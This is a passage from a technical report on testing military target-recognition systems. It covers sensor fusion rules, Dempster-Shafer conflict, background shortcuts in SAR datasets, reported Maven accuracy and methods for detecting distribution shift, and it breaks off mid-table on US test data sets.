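Testers can check whether the detectors' errors are independent by running both over the same empty scenes and counting the locations where both raise a false alarm. In 100,000 separate locations, they should expect about 10 if the errors are independent and about 108 if a tenth are shared.

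The system may catch a decoy that resembles a vehicle in only one modality, because the sensors disagree. If the decoy resembles a vehicle in every modality, the sensors all err for the same reason, and their agreement makes the system more confident in a false target.

### Testing the independence assumption on camouflaged vehicles

Wang and colleagues built a vehicle detector that relies on agreement between sensors. Their drone carried a thermal infrared camera, a multispectral camera that records 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, and a polarisation camera, which measures how surfaces change the orientation of light waves. They collected 3,726 synchronised sets of images of scale-model tanks and missile vehicles, in both metal and plastic versions, and a scale-model jeep. Each model filled only 0.01% to 0.03% of the polarisation image. They trained the detector on four fifths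 of the sets and tested it on the rest.

Each camera has its own detector. The software accepts a target if at least two detectors report the same class in the same place, or if a single detector reports it with a score above 0.75. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the published precision and recall (the probability of detection).

| System | Precision | Recall | False reports per 1,000 real targets |
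|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation alone | 0.917 | 0.616 | 56 |
| Multispectral alone | 0.923 | 0.586 | 49 |
| Infrared alone | 0.873 | 0.522 | 76 |
| Early fusion (stacked images) | 0.921 | 0.636 | 55 |
| Mid-level fusion, DEYOLO network | 0.969 | 0.487 | 16 |
| Mid-level fusion, CTF network | 0.840 | 0.683 | 130 |
| Late fusion by consensus | 0.899 | 0.704 | 79 |

Consensus found the most targets, but two of the single cameras had higher precision and fewer false reports. This doesn't make them better detectors, since consensus might have had fewer false reports at a stricter setting. Small differences also mean little here, because polarisation alone has different figures elsewhere in the paper (a precision of 0.877 and a recall of 0.577) for what appears to be the same detector.

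The agreement rule did far better than pooling the three detectors' boxes and removing duplicates with a standard method. At its best setting, the pooled version had similar recall (0.694) but a precision of only 0.460. Some of its false reports were probably leftover duplicates of real targets.

Wang and colleagues justify the voting by describing the detectors' results as "largely independent", but they did not count how often two detectors made the same mistake. By a rough calculation from their figures, an image has room for about 5,000 objects the size of the targets. False reports scattered independently at random would therefore rarely overlap, even with enlarged boxes, and the agreement rule would let very few through. The 79 false reports per 1,000 targets must then come mainly from lone detections above 0.75, from boxes too badly placed to count as hits, or from mistakes that two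 detectors made together, but the paper doesn't break them down.

The detectors are especially likely to make the same mistake when they misidentify an object. A plastic tank triggers all three at the same spot, where they can assign only four wrong labels, and "metal tank" is the obvious one. Physical conditions can also cause shared errors. The multispectral and polarisation cameras both rely on reflected light, so shade or darkness weakens both, and vibration of the drone can blur all three images. The detectors also share a network design and were trained on the same scenes.

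The paper gives examples of the sensors' different weaknesses. The infrared detector missed a metal tank because bare metal gives off little thermal radiation, and vegetation caused false detections in the multispectral images. These differences support using several cameras, but they don't show that the cameras' errors are independent. Flying over similar terrain without vehicles and counting joint false alarms would be a much better test.

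### Multiplying the evidence

Voting ignores most of the information in the scores. Bayesian combination uses it by multiplying likelihood ratios:

odds after both sensors = odds before × likelihood ratio of sensor 1 × likelihood ratio of sensor 2

In the search with 10 targets among a million locations, a score with a likelihood ratio of 99 means about a 0.1% chance of a target. A second independent score of the same strength raises the chance to about 9%, and a third to 91%. This calculation requires conditional independence: once we know whether a target is there, one sensor's score does not help predict the other's. If the second sensor were a copy of the first, the calculation would wrongly give 9% when the chance was still 0.1%.

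Venkatachalam and colleagues applied the method to pedestrian detection with a colour camera and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. To estimate the likelihood ratio for each score, they ran the existing detectors, which need no retraining, on a small set of examples with and without a pedestrian and compared how often that score occurred in each group.

Fog complicates this because it changes what both sensors' scores mean at once. The researchers therefore trained a small network to estimate the viewing conditions around each candidate and adjust each likelihood ratio, usually towards 1, where a ratio of 1 means no evidence either way. This also makes the independence assumption more plausible, since two sensors that both fail in fog may have unrelated errors once the fog is accounted for. On images with simulated fog, average precision was 56%, a relative improvement of 14%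 over fusion without the adjustment. The network estimates conditions from the colour image alone, so a problem with the camera can also change how much weight the lidar gets.

Bayesian combination can hide conflict between sensors. If one sensor has a likelihood ratio of 99 and the other 1/99, the product is 1 and the odds don't change, just as if both sensors had been switched off. An analyst who receives only the final probability can't tell strong disagreement from a complete lack of data.

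### Dempster-Shafer theory and Zadeh's example

Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, can express partial ignorance. A source distributes a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities as well as single ones. A blurred image might justify 0.6 for "truck" and 0.4 for "truck or launcher", without specifying how the 0.4 divides between the two. The belief in "truck" is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which includes all the weight that doesn't contradict it, is 1. For "launcher", belief is 0 and plausibility is 0.4.

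Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each value from one by each value from the other and assigning the product to the possibilities both values cover. The product of "truck" and "truck or launcher" goes to "truck", but "truck" and "launcher" have nothing in common, so their product counts as conflict. The rule discards all the conflict and scales up the remaining values so that they total 1.

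In 1984 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an example in which Dempster's rule produces certainty from two sources that almost entirely disagree. Sentz and Ferson (2002) retell it in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a report from the American Sandia laboratories. One doctor gives a patient a 0.99 chance of meningitis and a 0.01 chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 0.99 chance of concussion and a 0.01 chance of a brain tumour. They share only the tumour diagnosis, and the product of their values for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict, which Dempster's rule discards. The rule then divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, which gives the tumour a value of 1, or certainty. As *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows, the result is still 1 however small the doctors' two values for the tumour are, as long as both are above zero.

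This happens because each doctor assigned zero to the other's main diagnosis, and multiplying by zero rules out a diagnosis however strongly the other doctor supports it. Ordinary Bayesian fusion can fail in the same way. One remedy is to discount each source in advance by moving a share of its evidence to "any of these". With a 10% discount for each doctor, Dempster's rule gives about 0.47 each to meningitis and concussion, 0.01 to the tumour, and 0.05 to "any of these".

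Other repairs change how the conflict is handled. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* (2015) compares several on invented sensor data. In one case, the first sensor assigns 0.7 to a friendly type A platform, 0.2 to a hostile type B and 0.1 to a neutral type A. The second assigns 0.6 to the friendly type A, 0.2 to the hostile type B and 0.2 to a neutral type C, so the conflict between them is 0.54.

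| Rule | Friendly A | Hostile B | What happens to the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.91 | 0.09 | Discarded |
| Smets | 0.42 | 0.04 | Kept as a separate figure, 0.54 |
| Yager | 0.42 | 0.04 | Assigned to "any platform", 0.54 |
| Inagaki, halfway setting | 0.67 | 0.06 | Half as in Dempster's rule, half as in Yager's |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.42 | 0.04 | Assigned to combinations, including 0.26 to "friendly A or hostile B" |

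An operator shown 0.91 for "friendly" will probably stop looking, whereas 0.42 with a conflict of 0.54 gives the operator a reason to check. The Australian report then adds a third sensor, which assigns 0.6 to the neutral platform of type A and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Dempster's rule still yields 0.91 for "friendly", because the second sensor gave that neutral platform zero. Under Smets's rule, the conflict rises to 0.82.

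Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that users should check the level of conflict before accepting a result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that no theory sets a limit on acceptable conflict in advance, and that someone may have to make an important decision anyway. It also criticizes discounting as an improvised fix after a bad result. That criticism is fair, but testers can avoid the problem by measuring each sensor's reliability and fixing the discount before the system goes into use. Sentz and Ferson add that the right rule depends on the situation. Requiring agreement suits sources that are all reliable, while an either-or rule suits a group in which only one may be reliable.

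After combining the sensors' evidence, the software has to convert the result into ordinary probabilities before it can recommend a decision, and this step can reverse the answer. In another of the Australian cases, one sensor assigns 0.7 to the friendly platform and 0.2 to the hostile one. The other assigns 0.6 to "friendly or neutral" and 0.4 to "hostile". After combination with Dubois and Prade's rule, two common conversion methods make "friendly" the most likely answer, at 0.42 and 0.43. A third makes it "hostile", at 0.51, although neither sensor assigned that answer more than 0.4. The third method assigns nearly all the undecided evidence to any platform that already has some evidence of its own, and only the hostile one did. With a decision threshold of 0.5, only this method would identify the platform, and it would identify it as hostile. A test of the sensors and detectors would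 miss this because the conversion happens after them.

### How a single score hides a conflict

The consensus system for detecting camouflaged vehicles averages the scores of the detectors that reported a target, giving more weight to higher scores. In the simplest version, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 average to 0.75, the same result as two scores of 0.75. A working camera that found nothing is left out of the average, just as a missing camera would be.

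The software matches only reports of the same class, so it can't combine two reports that disagree about an object's class. If one detector labels an object a tank and another labels it a jeep, each with a score of 0.8, both pass the 0.75 threshold for unmatched reports, and the rules allow two vehicles in one place. If both scores are 0.7, the system reports nothing there.

In late fusion, engineers can at least find such cases by reading the rules. In early and mid-level fusion, a network learns how to combine the sensors and can come to rely on one of them. If most of the training images show vehicles in daylight, the colour camera is nearly always sufficient, so training quickly reduces errors through the colour features and does little to improve the infrared ones. The finished network performs well on test data from the same collection, but it gives the infrared camera too little weight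 at dusk, when that camera has the better evidence.

The opposite failure occurs when a network relies on a faulty sensor. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026), on driving scenes, reports that fusion with a corrupted sensor can do worse than a single working sensor. Sensor faults and small changes in the cameras' alignment lowered leading methods' scores by 5 to 16 percentage points on a combined measure of how well they outline and label a scene. A fusion method that estimates each sensor's reliability and gives less weight to doubtful image features lost 1.2 points under sensor failure, compared with about 5 for a strong competitor.

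Many networks calculate weights for their sensors, but displaying these to users as an explanation would be a mistake without further testing. *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical--SAR Object Detection* (2026), on combining optical and radar images, notes that such learned weights don't consistently match a sensor's real usefulness to the detector. A weight of 0.8 for radar therefore doesn't establish that the detection depended on the radar. Running the detector again without the radar image is more informative.

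Most recent research deals with sensors that are missing altogether. *ModalPatch* (2026) describes an add-on that predicts a missing sensor's features from earlier moments and weights them by their uncertainty. It raised the average precision of several driving systems by an average of 4.7 points when 10% of the sensor inputs were missing and 11.1 points when 30% were missing. Such predictions keep a system running through a short interruption, but if a vehicle leaves during that time, they may indicate that it is still there. A military system should therefore record which detections relied on predicted features.

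A missing sensor is also easier to handle than one that keeps sending plausible but wrong data, because the software can usually tell when no data have arrived but has no such sign that plausible data are wrong.

### Tests of sensor conflict

Testers can create conflicts on purpose, starting from recordings in which they know what was present.

| Change to the input | What a sound system does | Sign of a problem |
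|---|---|---|
| Remove one sensor | Continues with lower confidence and reports the loss | Scores don't change, or detection collapses |
| Delay one sensor | Uses time stamps to correct positions, or rejects old data | One vehicle becomes two, or a departed vehicle remains |
| Shift one sensor's image | Corrects small shifts and flags large ones | Matches with neighbouring objects |
| Pair data from different scenes | Flags the disagreement or abstains | One confident answer with no warning |

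Each test needs several levels of severity. A five-pixel shift is half the width of a ten-pixel drone but only a tenth of the width of a 50-pixel truck, so it makes sense to state shifts as a fraction of target size, as Raghavan and colleagues recommend. Testers should likewise state delays with the speed of the targets. False position or timing data, whether from a fault or an enemy, can have the same effect as a shift or delay, so these tests partly cover that problem too.

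Raghavan and colleagues also offer a useful design for testing degraded images, applying seven kinds of damage at five strengths to the visible image, the infrared image or both. Which camera was more robust depended on the damage. The strongest speckle noise raised the error bound from 0.148 to 0.375 for visible images but only from 0.162 to 0.222 for infrared. With the strongest blur, infrared was slightly worse, at 0.204 against 0.186 for visible images. These figures measure how well simple features separate birds from drones, so they don't directly show how often a real detector would be wrong. But a programme that tested only noise could easily pick the wrong camera as its backup.

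When a test uses contradictory inputs, each sensor should be correct in about half the cases. Otherwise a system that always follows the radar could pass because the radar is usually right. Testers can also replace one sensor's image with many unrelated ones. If the output never changes, the system isn't using that sensor, even if it is documented as a fusion system.

A system that abstains on every difficult image will make few errors on the rest, so testers need to report its abstention rate along with its error rate. Warnings that sensors conflict, like detections, can be mostly false when real cases are rare. Suppose a system flags 75% of conflicting scenes and 10% of consistent ones. If one scene in 100 contains a real conflict, 10,000 scenes will produce 75 justified warnings and 990 unnecessary ones, and operators would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

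The conflict figure from Dempster-Shafer theory could be the basis for such warnings, but it needs calibration too. Two sensors that both give 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the same three classes agree perfectly, yet their conflict comes to 0.46, close to the 0.54 in the Australian example. This is because the calculation counts products across different classes as conflict, such as the first sensor's 0.7 times the second's 0.2. Testers would first have to run the system on ordinary, consistent scenes to learn what level of conflict is normal.

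Published studies rarely test fusion systems with deliberately contradictory inputs. Wang and colleagues, for example, compared three cameras with one but did not report such a test. Conflict tests also can't reveal mistakes that all the sensors make together. To find those, testers need scenes with no real targets but with decoys and ordinary objects that resemble targets in several modalities at once.

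## Performance outside the conditions of the training data

Decoys are one of many things that can appear in the field but were missing from a model's training data. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the model processes in use. Error rates measured in a test apply only to conditions like those of the test, so a shift can change the model's error rate even if the model stays the same.

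### Which shifts raise false alarms and which raise misses

| What changes | Examples | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Target | New variant, turned turret, open hatches, battle damage | More misses and misidentifications; false alarms on empty ground stay the same |
| Sensor | Viewing angle, resolution, radar band | Either can rise, because both targets and clutter look different |
| Environment | Snow, forest, city | Unfamiliar clutter raises false alarms; cover and low contrast raise misses |
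| Adversary | Camouflage, decoys, jamming | Camouflage raises misses, decoys raise false alarms, jamming can do either |

Even small sensor shifts can matter. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review from China's National University of Defense Technology, reports that in synthetic-aperture radar (SAR), even a slight change of viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes. Unlike other shifts, adversary shifts are deliberate. An enemy who finds a net that hides one launcher will put it on the others, so results against last year's camouflage may be a poor guide to performance against this year's.

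The effect of a shift also depends on whether it moves all the scores or only those of the targets. Suppose a detector has a threshold of 3.72, and its raw scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for empty locations and on 5 for targets.

| Situation | False-alarm probability | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| A new sensor raises every score by 1 | 0.0033 | 0.99 |
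| Snow lowers the targets' scores by 2 | 0.0001 | 0.24 |
| Snow, with the threshold lowered to 1.72 | 0.043 | 0.90 |

With the new sensor, only the threshold is wrong, and raising it by 1 restores the original performance exactly. In snow, no threshold can restore it, because targets and clutter have become harder to tell apart. Lowering the threshold until the detector finds 90% of the targets again would produce 43,000 false alarms per million locations instead of 100, so for snow the detector needs retraining or a different sensor.

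### MSTAR and the background shortcut

Much of the public research on how radar recognition performs outside its training conditions uses MSTAR, a set of radar images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. The standard version covers ten vehicles, including the T-72 tank, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image is a small cut-out with one vehicle in the middle, and the network has to name it. The test therefore measures only misidentification, not how often a network reports a vehicle where there is none.

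Under the standard operating condition, networks are trained on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and tested on images taken at 15°. The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar looks. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) puts the accuracy of current networks at about 99%, or roughly 30 errors in 3,203 test images. In 1998, Ross and colleagues also described several extended operating conditions, with larger changes in, for example, the depression angle or the target's configuration. Zhou and colleagues write that models trained under the standard condition often do worse under the extended ones.

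The two-degree difference in the standard test is very small, and the ground around the vehicles hardly changes. In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using clutter that the training and test images had in common. Shaya describes later studies that confirmed this. One group trained a network on clutter alone and reached over 40% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. Another removed the clutter from the images given to a trained network, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Hiding the vehicle instead lowered accuracy to 27%. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) adds that the correlated backgrounds in MSTAR normally conceal this problem, so a good test score does not reveal it.

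Shaya repeated the experiment with a modern network, ConvNeXt. He blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, which left only a 16-pixel border of ground, and trained the network on these borders. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time.

He then did the same with ATRNet-STAR, a newer and harder Chinese data set of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. In its scene-change test, networks are trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

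| Test | Full image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The standard ATRNet-STAR figures are probably too high. The test splits the images at random, so near-identical views of the same vehicle, taken from slightly different directions, appear in both the training and the test data.

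Most of what the network had learned from the background was specific to the training scenes. In new scenes with the vehicle removed, it reached only 6.9%, barely more than the 5.2% it achieved from the position of the blanked square alone. Part of a vehicle's radar shadow may also extend beyond the square and reveal the vehicle's shape, but that should help in new scenes too.

In the new scenes, accuracy was 8 points higher when the images showed only the vehicle, so the background had been causing errors. That is a small part of the total drop from the 96.8% accuracy on the training scenes. The "vehicle only" images may understate the effect of the background, because about two thirds of the visible square is still ground (the square is 80 pixels wide and the typical box round a vehicle is 45). The training data were also narrow, with nearly four fifths of the images from the sandstone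 scene.

### Changes of viewing angle and gaps in the library

In another experiment on ATRNet-STAR, Shaya trained networks on 230 images of each vehicle type, all from one depression angle, and tested them on images from the other angles. The figures in bold are for held-out images from the training angle.

| Training angle | Test at 15° | Test at 30° | Test at 45° | Test at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
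| 15° | **88%** | 55% | 41% | 22% |
| 30° | 59% | **88%** | 71% | 30% |
| 45° | 47% | 72% | **89%** | 42% |
| 60° | 30% | 39% | 50% | **83%** |

On average, accuracy falls from 87% at the training angle to 58% at 15 degrees away from it, 39% at 30 and 26% at 45. The drop varies widely even for equal changes in angle. Going from 30° to 45° lowers accuracy by 17 points, but going from 45° to 60° lowers it by 48. Shaya suggests that shadows and the strongest reflections change fastest when the radar points steeply down, though he didn't test this.

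Training at more angles didn't help when the total number of images stayed the same. For a test at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71%, while splitting the same number of images between 15° and 30° gave 64%. Extra angles might help if each came with extra data.

A reference library that covers most vehicles at a given angle can make a network worse at identifying the missing ones than a library that covers none at that angle. In one version of the experiment, 30 of the 40 vehicle types had training images at both 15° and 60°, while the other ten had them only at 15°. In tests at 60°, the network identified those ten types correctly 9% of the time, down from 22% when no type had training images at 60°. About 98% of its wrong answers named one of the 30 types, compared with the 77% expected if the errors were spread evenly. The network had apparently learned that any image taken at 60° must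 show one of the 30. It identified those 30 types correctly 69% of the time, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

Military image libraries probably have gaps of this kind. An air force can image its own trucks from every angle, but it may have only a few images of a rare enemy launcher, all from one direction. The system would then tend to misidentify the launcher as a familiar vehicle.

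### Radar recognition in 2025 and 2026

Zhou and colleagues consider the older benchmarks nearly saturated. On SSDD, a set of ship images, average precision rose from 78.8% in 2017 to 99.6% in 2024. On a newer set of aircraft images, the best result they list is 90.8%. They also write that nobody has systematically checked how well these detectors work in bad weather or when targets are partly hidden or change shape, and that most studies don't publish their code.

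Researchers have responded partly with larger data sets. The open radar detection sets since 2017 in the review all come from China. One of them, SARDet-100k, has about 117,000 images of ships, aircraft, vehicles and infrastructure.

Another response is to pretrain a model on many unlabelled radar images before teaching it specific targets. SARATR-X was trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. Shaya found that it relied less on the vehicle than ConvNeXt did, even though ConvNeXt learned from ordinary photographs. Both scored 99.1% on full MSTAR images, but with the vehicle removed SARATR-X scored 79.2% and ConvNeXt 73.3%.

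In the new scenes of ATRNet-STAR, SARATR-X reached 16.8% and ConvNeXt 22.8%. The order is reversed in the official benchmark, with SARATR-X at 19.5% and ConvNeXt at 16.5%, so it's unclear which model is better, but all four figures are far too low for practical use. Shaya suggests that the background effect may be stronger because filling in hidden parts of an image teaches a model a great deal about the texture of the ground, but he did not test this, and he tried only one radar model with one training recipe.

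*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the US technology-policy think tank SCSP, is much more optimistic. It calls computer vision for intelligence imagery mature and says the problem is that US agencies have been slow to adopt it. It cites detecting changes across wide areas and tracking objects over time as proven functions. The claim of maturity is fairly plausible for change detection, because comparing a place with earlier images of it cancels out much of the background. The claim is harder to accept for identifying vehicle types in a place where nobody has tested the model.

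### Synthetic training data

Developers who can't collect images of enemy equipment often generate them. For radar, software calculates the echoes from a 3D model of the vehicle. SARSIM, a Danish dataset from 2017, contains 21,168 simulated images, compared with 14,557 measured ones in MSTAR. But a 3D model may leave out dents, mud, loose equipment and the reflections between a vehicle and uneven ground. Zhou and colleagues write that differences between simulated and measured data often limit the direct use of simulations.

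The accuracy a network loses by training on synthetic rather than measured images depends on the simulator and the vehicle, so each programme has to measure its own loss. Developers can train one network on synthetic images and another on measured images of the same vehicles at the same angles, then compare their accuracy on new measured images.

The experiment with the incomplete library points to another risk. If all the launcher images are synthetic and all the truck images are measured, a network can learn to classify any image that looks measured as a truck. It would then do well on held-out data from the same mixture but miss real launchers. Adding synthetic trucks to the training data would reduce this risk, and the final test has to include some real launchers.

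### The Air Force's 25% and Maven's 60%

Discussions of this problem often cite two accuracy figures from military users. The older comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes his remarks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed the article in its 13 December news roundup.

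Simpson described an experimental target-recognition program that first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. He said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but reported 90% confidence in its answers, and he blamed the training data.

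Both numbers are approximate, and Simpson didn't explain how the testers defined a correct answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change caused the drop. A drop of that size is plausible, though, because Shaya's networks fell to 22% between 15° and 60° with the same radar and the same vehicles. Simpson's example is five years old and is best read as an early illustration of a model that is wrong with high confidence, not as a measure of current Air Force systems.

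The other figure compares Maven with soldiers and comes from Bloomberg reporting. York (2024) writes in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent, that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, applies the 84% and 60% to "objects" in general and says the people were analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The Brennan Center, a US legal institute, links the 60% to good weather.

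The accounts give the same numbers but differ on what those numbers measure. They also omit the number of images and the false alarms on empty ground, so the comparison shows only that Maven recognised fewer objects than the soldiers did, not which of them reported more targets that weren't there.

Bloomberg's Katrina Manson, who has written a book about Maven, told The Wire China in a 2026 interview that models that worked in the desert scored 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, she said, scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The models couldn't recognise tanks or objects in snow, and they couldn't tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so they were no use for assessing damage.

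US forces then collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had the models retrained, sometimes overnight, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Scores recovered, but Manson points out that this took time, which forces may not have in the opening days of a war.

Unlike the figures so far, an older one isolates false reports. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its early use in Somalia, which means its precision was below 50%. In one raid in those years, however, a model noticed a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

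Later public information on accuracy is mostly qualitative. From 2023, the Pentagon collected many images of Chinese ships, and its models can now sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy at sea is still well below what users want, and that a little spray on the lens can interrupt tracking on a boat with one camera. In May 2025, an NGA official gave Defense One a figure for speed, saying that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80%, partly because of better models. The 60% and 30% figures describe models that have since been retrained, and no updated figures have been published.

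### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Retraining can begin only after someone notices that the model is failing. A low confidence score is the simplest warning sign, but in Simpson's example the scores stayed high. Many developers instead measure how far an image lies from the training images, using the features that the network calculates from it. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)

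Here x is the new image's list of features, m is the average list for one class of training images, and C is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them. An image that is 3 standard deviations from the average in one feature and 4 in another has D² = 9 + 16 = 25, so D = 5. The software flags an image if its distance from the nearest class exceeds a limit that 99% of held-out familiar images stay below.

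With such a limit, the software will flag about 1% of familiar images, provided that those in use resemble the held-out ones. The limit does not guarantee what share of unfamiliar images the software will flag. If the features mostly describe the background, the software may flag a familiar truck because it is in snow and miss an unfamiliar launcher because it is on familiar grass. Testers should therefore try unfamiliar objects on familiar backgrounds, and the reverse.

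Some shifts are easier to detect from the records that come with an image. The software normally has the radar's viewing angle, so Shaya proposes comparing it with the nearest angle in the library for each possible vehicle and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This doesn't require a better network, but it covers only recorded conditions, and sensor logs won't show changes such as a new type of camouflage net.

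### Monitoring for drift

Drift monitoring compares a batch of recent data with a reference batch instead of judging one image at a time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of scores below each value in the two batches and uses the largest difference. With 1,000 independent scores in each batch, a difference of more than about 6 percentage points would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

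The test assumes that scores are independent, but scores from video are not. If the 1,000 recent scores come from only 30 separate stretches of ground, the difference would have to exceed about 25 points to be equally convincing. Frequent testing also produces false warnings: a monitor that runs every hour at the 5% level will raise an average of 1.2 false warnings a day when nothing has changed.

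Even a real change in the data doesn't necessarily cause the model to make more mistakes. A new camera setting, for example, can slightly alter every image without affecting accuracy. But ten new decoys among a million locations may all become false alarms, even though they barely change the overall distribution.

Measuring a model's errors requires knowing the correct answers, and analysts provide some of these when they review detections. If a model normally produces ten independent false alarms a day, 20 or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 290, so a day like that deserves investigation. But analysts who review detections see only what the model flagged. To find misses, someone has to search places where the model detected nothing, and with 10 targets among a million locations, a random sample of 10,000 would usually contain none. A more practical check is to park friendly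 vehicles at known positions in the search area and count how many the model finds, though this reveals little about enemy vehicles that look different.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a permitted error rate α, the basic version works as follows:

1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training.
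2. For each one, calculate 1 minus the model's score for the correct class. A high value means that the model gave the right answer a low score.
3. Sort the values from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, list every class for which 1 minus the score is no higher than that value.

With 99 images and α = 0.1, the relevant value is the 90th. Suppose it is 0.75. The object by the treeline scored 0.6 for truck, 0.3 for launcher and 0.1 for everything else. Subtracting each score from 1 gives 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Only the first two are below 0.75, so the software would report "truck or launcher" instead of only "truck".

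The list contains the correct class at least 90% of the time. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce long lists. The formal assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 images was equally likely.

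A shift in conditions breaks that assumption. If the 99 images show vehicles in the desert and the new one shows a vehicle in snow, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also holds only on average over all objects. If 90% of the objects are trucks and 10% are launchers, a system can reach 90% overall by including the right class for 95% of the trucks and only 45% of the launchers. Setting a separate limit for each class solves this, but it requires enough images of real launchers.

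Statisticians have developed versions of the method for changing conditions. One gives more weight to the set-aside images that most resemble the new data. It requires a good estimate of how the mix of images has changed, and it assumes that an image with a given appearance is as likely to show a launcher as it was before. An enemy can make that assumption false by using decoys. Another version makes the lists longer after each error and shorter after each success, so that the long-run error rate approaches the chosen one. It needs the correct answer soon after each prediction, but in a war that answer may arrive weeks later or not at all.

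### A 1.4% alarm budget in an industrial network

A false-alarm threshold set on recorded data also relies on normal conditions staying the same. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang, October 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. The study is about detecting cyberattacks on industrial control systems, but it also involves fusing several kinds of data.

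The researchers used records from a test installation with real controllers and a simulated chemical reactor. Three data streams came from the computers, the controllers and the network between them, and a fourth contained physical measurements. They trained a detector for each stream on part of a 52-hour recording of normal operation. They then standardised the four detectors' scores, added them, and set the threshold so that 1.4% of one-minute windows in the training data exceeded it.

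The detectors then ran on a separate 21-hour recording that contained 32 labelled attack actions. The combined detector was in alarm for 93% to 95% of the windows without a labelled action. Over a full day, a 1.4% rate would mean about 20 minutes of alarms, and a 94% rate would mean more than 22 hours.

The two recordings differed even before the first attack. A simple classifier given only data from before that attack could identify without error which recording a window of computer, controller or network data came from. A detector could therefore appear to recognise attacks when it was partly recognising the recording, much as radar networks recognised the ground in MSTAR. Combining these three streams didn't solve the problem, because all three differed between the recordings. When Ozbek and colleagues compared the attacks with quiet periods from the same recording, the physical measurements,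 which had looked weakest, were the most useful single stream.

The near-constant alarm also made detection look better than it was. The combined detector found 96% of attack actions under a lenient rule that counts an action as found if any alarm overlaps it. Under that rule, one long alarm could count for many actions, and one alarm lasted 3.8 hours. When each continuous alarm could count for only one action, the detector found 12%.

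Some of the alarms may have been justified, since the effects of an attack can continue after the labelled action ends. Ozbek and colleagues also caution that the mismatch doesn't by itself show that conditions drifted during the second recording, because the two recordings may have differed from the start. On a second industrial data set, the differences between recordings had much smaller and less consistent effects.

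A failure this large is easy to find with a local check. If the false-alarm rate is really 1.4%, the chance of three or more alarms in 20 independent quiet windows is about 0.3%. At a rate of 94%, nearly all 20 would raise an alarm. Before anyone relies on a target-recognition system in a new area, the unit moving it there could run the same check on 20 separate stretches of ground that the unit knows to be empty.

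## The American test sequence, from data set to field trial

An American system should have gone through months or years of testing before a unit runs a check on 20 empty stretches of ground, which takes a few hours. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 sets out the procedures that operational testers must follow for systems with AI. It concentrates on models trained with labelled examples and excludes generative AI. The department's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing offers advice to government test teams and summarises four frameworks from the Pentagon's AI office, which cover the model, its integration into a larger system, its users, and operational tests.

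Suppose the Army is buying a drone that carries a synthetic-aperture radar and an infrared camera. Each sensor has its own detection model, and fusion software combines the models' outputs into a list of likely missile launchers for an analyst on the ground.

### The four data sets

The manual divides the data for such a system into four sets.

| Data set | Who holds it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
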